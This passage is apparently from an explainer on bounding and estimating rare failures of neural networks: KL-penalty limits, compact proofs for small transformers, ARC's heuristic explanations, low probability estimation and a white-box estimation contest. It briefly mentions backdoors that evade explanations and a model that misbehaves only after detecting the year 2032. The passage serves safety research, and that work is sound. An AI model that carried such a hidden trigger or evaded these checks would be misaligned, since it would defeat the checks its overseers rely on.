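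A bound on the score is more useful with a KL penalty. If a sigmoid keeps the final score between 0 and 1, the optimal policy under a penalty of weight β makes no response more than e^(1/β) times as likely as it was at the start. With β = 0.2 this factor is 148, so bad responses with a starting probability of 1 in 100,000 stay below 0.15%. With β = 0.1 the factor is 22,026 and the limit is 22%. If scores instead range from −32 to 32 and β = 0.1, the factor is e^640, which is too large to give a useful limit.

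This calculation assumes that training finds the best penalised policy exactly. If we assume only that training doesn't lower the penalised reward, the KL divergence is at most 1/β. For β = 0.2 the limit is 5, which allows bad responses up to 49% of the time. A larger β gives a better guarantee, but it restricts good responses just as much. If training can raise a response's probability by at most a factor of 148, an excellent answer that the starting policy gives once in 100,000 attempts stays below 0.15%.

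## Small networks: estimating failures too rare to sample

Several of the earlier limits on a policy's bad responses depend on q, the probability of those responses before training. By the 3/n rule, a tester needs about 3 billion independent tests with no failures to show that q is below one in a billion. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) hopes to calculate such probabilities from a network's weights instead. So far, researchers have done this only for small networks, most of which have random weights or a very simple task.

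### Proofs that use an understanding of the weights

*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal et al., 2024) proves lower bounds on the accuracy of 151 small transformers. Each transformer reads four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and has to output the largest. The bounds apply to accuracy over all 64^4 (about 17 million) possible inputs, unlike proofs that cover only a small ball around one image.

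For networks this small, running every input gives the exact share, which averages 99.92%. This takes about 2^47 (140 trillion) arithmetic operations. If each input had ten numbers instead of four, there would be 69 billion times as many inputs.

The researchers therefore studied how the networks find the largest number. Each network has one attention head, a component that takes a weighted average of information from different positions in the input. Raising a number by 1 multiplies its weight by about 3.4, so a 50 gets about 41 times the weight of a 47. The head then copies the numbers with the most weight into the answer, and the order of the numbers hardly matters.

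This structure allows a much shorter proof. For the input 10, 3, 50, 7 and any wrong answer, the right answer's lead over the wrong one, multiplied by a suitable positive number, is a sum with one term per position. If we ignore the small effect of order, this sum is the average of the sums for 10, 10, 50, 7 and for 3, 3, 50, 7. If the network is right on those two inputs, both sums are positive and so is their average, which means the network is right on the original input too. The proof therefore only has to check inputs with at most three different numbers, assuming the worst about their order.

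### Shorter proofs give weaker bounds

Gross and colleagues tried 102 ways of constructing a proof. The table shows five of them, with averages over the 151 networks.

| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 2^47 | 99.92% |
| Check inputs with at most three different numbers | 2^25 | 95.3% |
| Bound parts of the network separately, with a correction for shared variables | 2^21 | 70.2% |
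| The same without the correction | 2^21 | 34.9% |
| Simplify the path around the attention head, with a crude bound on the error | 2^21 | 0.0003% |

The second proof takes about 4 million times fewer operations than the first and loses less than 5 percentage points. The shorter proofs lose much more because, like interval bounds, they combine worst cases that cannot occur together. For example, if one term is y and another is −y, with y between 0 and 10, bounding them separately gives a lower bound of −10 for a sum that is always 0. The correction moves the part of the second term that depends only on y into the first term before computing the bounds.

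Small errors that follow no pattern are harder to bound. The head's attention scores come from multiplying several matrices, and almost all the variation in the result follows one pattern, about 620 times as strong as the next, in which larger numbers get more attention. But when the researchers simplified each matrix separately and assumed that the leftover errors combined in the worst way, their bound on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, which made the guarantee trivial. They had no short argument that the errors could not combine this way.

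At a fixed proof length, the guarantee tended to be higher for networks that the explanation fitted better, meaning those in which the main pattern was more dominant. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore presents compact proofs as a way to grade any explanation of a network's mechanism.

### Estimates instead of guarantees

ARC supported this research but doubts that proofs can work for large networks. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* argues that a proof must bound every way in which a network's parts could interact, including interactions unrelated to the behaviour in question. Proving that something has no structure is also hard in general. For example, the digits of π look random, so it is sensible to guess that a tenth of them are zeros, but ARC considers a proof out of reach.

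ARC's alternative is a heuristic explanation, which gives the best estimate of a network's behavior by assuming its parts are unrelated unless someone has identified a relationship. For the networks that pick the largest number, ARC estimated the small errors instead of bounding them, and its estimates came much closer to the true accuracy than the proofs did.

A heuristic estimate is not a bound, so it can be far too optimistic if an attacker has planted a backdoor that the explanation does not include. To account for backdoors, ARC expects that it will have to build the explanation as the network trains.

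### Surprise accounting

ARC grades heuristic explanations by counting bits of surprise. An event with probability p has a surprise of log2(1/p) bits, so one coin toss that lands heads has a surprise of 1 bit. The grade is

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise that remains given the explanation

and lower is better. The first term counts the facts about the network that the explanation uses without giving a reason for them. It corresponds to the length of a proof, and the second term corresponds to how loose the bound is.

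ARC's example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with eight true-or-false inputs. It looks random but outputs TRUE for all 256 combinations of inputs. The table shows how the total falls as the explanation improves.

| What the explanation includes | Surprise of the explanation | Estimated chance of TRUE | Remaining surprise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 bits | 50% | 256 bits | 256 bits |
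| The last gate is an OR | 1 bit | 75% | 106.25 bits | 107.25 bits |
| Also how the NOT gates in the two halves correspond | 16 bits | 78.1% | 91.17 bits | 107.17 bits |
| Also that each AND in one half corresponds to an OR in the other | 23 bits | 100% | 0 bits | 23 bits |

The last explanation is a proof because it shows that one half of the circuit is the negation of the other. In a smaller version, one half might compute "a and not b" and the other "not a, or b". One of these is always true, so their OR is always TRUE.

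The third explanation misses some structure, so it predicts that the circuit will output FALSE for 56 of the 256 inputs, but the circuit never does. In another circuit, missing structure could just as easily lead to an estimate that leaves out real failures.

### From rare events to unseen inputs

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, turned the aim into a problem with measurable answers, called low probability estimation. Given a model M, a precisely stated input distribution D and a yes-or-no property C of the output, the task is to estimate

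the probability that C(M(x)) = 1 when x comes from D

when this probability is too small to measure by sampling.

Some failures occur only on inputs unlike anything in the tests. Hilton (2025), in *Low probability estimation*, gives the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. Wu and Hilton suggest choosing a distribution wide enough to give every input the model might meet at least a tiny probability. If no input is more than 10^9 times as likely in use as under this distribution, and the failure probability under it is 10^−15, then the failure rate in use is at most one in a million. The method would have to calculate a probability this small from the weights.

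The definition of failure must be very strict, because the model may meet a loose definition by accident on strange inputs. A computer must also be able to check whether the definition is met. For example, Wu and Hilton suggest using another language model to check code for bugs. The estimate is then of how often that second model flags a failure, which may differ from the true failure rate if it makes mistakes.

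### Searching and extrapolating

Wu and Hilton tested four methods of estimating how likely a model is to output a particular next token when that output is rare. They used transformers with one, two and four layers and eight input distributions, such as random strings of Python code or Spanish words, and drew each token independently. To find the true probabilities, they ran each model on 2^32 (about 4.3 billion) inputs per distribution. They then picked 256 target tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000, and allowed each method the equivalent of 65,536 runs. A one-in-a-billion token has only a 0.007% chance of appearing in that many ordinary samples.

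Two of the methods use importance sampling, which draws inputs from a different distribution where the event is common and corrects for the change. Suppose the model chooses the target only when the first two tokens are both "red", and each is "red" with probability 1/1,000. The true probability of this event is one in a million. If we draw "red" half the time in each position, the event happens in a quarter of the samples. Each of these inputs is 4/1,000,000 as likely under the original distribution as under the new one, so we count it as 4/1,000,000 of an event. The average is 1/4 × 4/1,000,000, which equals the true probability.

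A good new distribution is hard to find. One method uses gradients to increase the probability of tokens that raise the target's score, but it treats each position separately. The other takes a random walk through whole inputs, changing one token at a time, so it can find tokens that matter only in combination.

The other two methods extrapolate from the model's activations without looking for an input that causes the event. The simpler one measures how far the target's score falls below the highest score and fits a curve based on the normal distribution to these gaps. The better one splits the model's final vector into two parts and combines the first part from each run with the second part from all the other runs, so 65,536 runs produce about 4.3 billion artificial vectors.

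The recombination assumes that the two parts are independent, but the method only ensures that they are uncorrelated. For example, let a be −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability and let b = a². They are uncorrelated, but a = 1 never occurs with b = 0. Recombining them would still give that pair a probability of 1/9.

Both importance sampling methods beat both extrapolation methods. The simple curve was barely better than always guessing the same well-chosen number. The random walk worked best on the larger models, where combinations of tokens probably matter more.

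Importance sampling cannot work if nobody can find an input that triggers the event. Wu and Hilton's example is a model that computes SHA-256, a cryptographic function that turns any input into 256 bits that look random. Finding an input that produces a chosen output is infeasible, but 2^−256 is a good estimate of that output's probability. Extrapolation might also lead to new training methods, because engineers could train a model to lower the estimated probability of failure. Doing this with importance sampling amounts to adversarial training, which Bukharin and colleagues used on reward models.

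### Scoring an estimate of a tiny probability

The ranking of these methods depends on the error measure. Wu and Hilton use r − ln r − 1, where r is the true probability divided by the estimate. An estimate ten times too low has an error of 6.7, while one ten times too high has an error of only 1.4. An estimate of zero has an infinite error, and importance sampling often gives zero when it fails to find a triggering input. Wu and Hilton therefore adjusted every method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which an engineer would not know in practice.

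Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, propose a score that needs no such adjustment. For a true probability q and an estimate p, it is

∫ from q to p of (t − q) / (t + ε)^α dt

A small positive ε keeps the loss finite when p is 0. The parameter α sets the penalty for underestimating relative to overestimating. The two penalties are about equal at α = 1.5, and setting α = 2 and ε = 0 gives Wu and Hilton's score. Parulekar and Liu weight the losses when averaging over targets so that a tenfold error counts about the same for a probability of 10^−9 as for 10^−5.

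They also introduce a new method that replaces one very rare event with a series of common ones:

1. Fit a distribution to the model's final vectors and draw many points from it.
2. Keep the points at which the target token comes closest to having the highest score.
3. Copy the survivors and move the copies around at random, without letting them fall below the current threshold.
4. Repeat with higher thresholds until the target wins, then multiply the shares that survived each round.

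If 10% of the points survive each round, nine rounds reach one in a billion.

With α = 1.5, this method beat all the earlier ones on the one-layer and four-layer models and tied with recombination on the two-layer model. With α = 2, recombination did better because it tends to overestimate. An engineer worried about missing a catastrophe might therefore prefer recombination, even though it is less accurate overall.

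The new method's points may not be the vectors of any text, which is the embedding gap again. The result also depends on whether the fitted distribution models extreme values accurately, and Parulekar and Liu trace some severe underestimates to errors in that part of the fit. The reference values are noisy too. A one-in-a-billion event occurs only about four times in 4.3 billion runs, so the measured probability can easily be off by half.

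These experiments concern a single token chosen by a fixed rule. According to Parulekar and Liu, Angell and colleagues (2026) studied whole harmful answers to a fixed prompt. They modified the model's activations to make harmful answers common, then used importance sampling to estimate how often the original model gives them. This is closer to the failures that matter in practice, but it measures the risk for one prompt rather than for a range of unseen ones.

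### The matching sampling principle

ARC now aims to do at least as well as sampling by reasoning from a network's structure. ARC's *Competing with sampling* gives the example of a failure that requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million. Someone who knows this structure can estimate each probability separately, with about 3 million runs in total, and multiply them to get 10^−18. Observing the failure directly would take about 10^18 runs.

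Averaging the output over 1/ε² random runs gives an expected squared error of ε² times the output's variance. ARC's general conjecture, the matching sampling principle, is that a "mechanistic" method can always do as well in about the same time, given a suitable explanation of the network. The explanation can be about as long as the list of weights and doesn't have to be understandable to people.

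ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic", but roughly, a mechanistic method deduces its answer from the network's structure without assuming that a sample is typical. Suppose the known structure suggests an average output of 0, and a check of 100 of the 2^n possible inputs gives 1 each time. Sampling would estimate the average as 1. A mechanistic method would estimate it as 100/2^n, because nothing in the known structure connects those inputs to the others.

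An explanation could satisfy the first version of the conjecture just by containing the answer. ARC therefore requires good estimates on average over many randomly chosen questions about the same network. Another version requires that finding the explanation take at most about as much computation as training the network.

The conjecture is limited to matching sampling because some behaviour has no structure to exploit. If a network's average depends on 1,024 outputs that are effectively coin tosses, nobody can do much better than checking as many of them as time allows.

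### Passing a distribution through the layers

In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (May 2026), Wu, Lecomte and colleagues at ARC did what the title describes for networks of fully connected layers with random weights. The task is to estimate each output's average over all inputs, where the inputs are independent numbers from a standard normal distribution.

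The algorithm carries an approximate description of the input distribution through the layers without running the network on any input. For example, suppose a ReLU unit has weights 0.6 and 0.8 on two independent inputs that each follow a standard normal distribution. Its weighted sum has a variance of 0.36 + 0.64 = 1, so it also follows a standard normal distribution. The ReLU's output then has a mean of 1/√(2π), or about 0.40, and a variance of 1/2 − 1/(2π), or about 0.34. Both formulas are exact over the whole input distribution.

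Units in the next layer add up many such outputs. In a wide random network, the distribution of these sums is close to a bell curve, so the algorithm can apply the same kind of formula again. It improves the approximation by tracking cumulants, which are numbers that describe a distribution's shape. First-order cumulants are averages, and second-order cumulants are variances and covariances. Higher-order cumulants are zero for a bell curve, so they measure how far the distribution departs from one. If the algorithm tracks cumulants up to order K in a network with n units per layer, its squared error shrinks in proportion to 1/n^K.

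For a network of width n, sampling takes time proportional to n²/ε² to reach a squared error of ε². The best version of the algorithm takes time proportional to n/ε², so its advantage grows with width. The proof assumes a fixed number of layers, a sufficiently small ε and polynomial activation functions, but the experiments used ReLU.

With 256 units per layer, the algorithm beat sampling by a factor of around 1,000 for two hidden layers and 10 to 100 for four. With eight hidden layers, sampling did better than the fourth-order version. These comparisons count arithmetic operations. The current code often takes longer to run than sampling, which ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* attributes to a lack of optimisation.

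For the rare-event test, the researchers replaced the last ReLU with a rule that outputs 1 if its input exceeds 3 and 0 otherwise, so the average output is the probability that the input exceeds 3. They gave the algorithm about as much computation as 5,695 samples require. With that many samples, sampling is worse than guessing zero once the probability falls below 1 in 5,695. The algorithm's relative error stayed under 30% for probabilities 100 times lower, about 1 in 570,000, and it outperformed all the alternatives down to nearly 1 in 57 million.

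A small network was also trained to imitate a random one by minimising the calculated error, without drawing any samples. This worked but was slightly less efficient than ordinary training. If this method improves, it could teach a network to avoid a dangerous event that never appears in the training data.

### Deeper networks

ARC acknowledges that its methods break down as networks get deeper. To improve them, it organised a contest with AIcrowd, a platform for machine-learning competitions. Contestants receive the weights of random ReLU networks and estimate each unit's average output within a fixed number of operations. They may use any method, including sampling, but ARC strongly expected that the best possible algorithms would not sample.

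In the first phase, the networks had 32 layers of 256 units. AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* reports that the best methods tended to be variations of sampling. For the second phase, the organisers switched to 16 layers of 1,024 units to make methods like ARC's more competitive. Submissions for that phase closed on 17 October 2026.

*A technique census of Phase 1*, a participant's survey of the published entries, helps explain the first result. One entrant found that ARC's third-order algorithm outperformed sampling by a factor of 46 at four layers but only 1.3 at 32, where the algorithm also became unstable. Another method, which tracks only averages and variances, had about 40 times the squared error of plain sampling. Each layer adds a small error to the average, and later layers pass it on without shrinking it.

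Calculation can still make sampling more accurate. One entrant calculated the average activations at the sixth layer, compared them with the averages in the sample, and used the differences to correct the final estimate for how unrepresentative the sample was. This improved accuracy by a factor of 2.4. The survey covers only what contestants chose to publish, and the leading entrants had published nothing.

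### Trained networks

Training is a larger obstacle than depth. In a random network, departures from a bell curve become less important at each higher order, so the algorithm can ignore all but the first few orders. But training can make particular high-order departures important. ARC hopes to tell the algorithm which ones to track and to update this information at every training step.

ARC's *AlgZoo* is a collection of tiny trained networks that shows how far there is to go. Some of them read a sequence of numbers and report the position of the second largest:

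| Parameters | Length of sequence | Accuracy | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | About 99.99% | Complete |
| 32 | 3 | 98.5% | More or less complete |
| 432 | 10 | 95.3% | Incomplete |

The smallest network compares a multiple of the first number with a multiple of the second, and it uses different multiples in each of six regions of the input plane. In four regions, its answer is always right. In the other two, the multiples differ by about 1 part in 2,048, so the network fails only when the two numbers are almost equal. The geometry gives an error rate of about 1 in 13,000, very close to the measured rate. Measuring it by sampling would take tens of thousands of runs.

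This method checks every region, and the number of regions grows exponentially with the length of the sequence. For the network with 432 parameters, ARC looked for units with a recognisable purpose and found five among the 16. One tracks the largest number so far, and others track the largest number with one position left out. Most of the remaining units have dense connections, and the errors in ARC's approximate descriptions add up. ARC would regard an estimate of this network's accuracy that matched sampling as a major breakthrough.

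For a reward model, the input distribution would also be hard to specify. ARC's algorithm for random networks starts from a simple formula for the input distribution, but a reward model's inputs come from a policy that has no such formula. Wu and Hilton suggest defining the distribution precisely by using a second network to generate the inputs. For a reward model, that network could be the policy itself, but the method would then have to analyse both networks together and repeat the estimate as training changes the policy.
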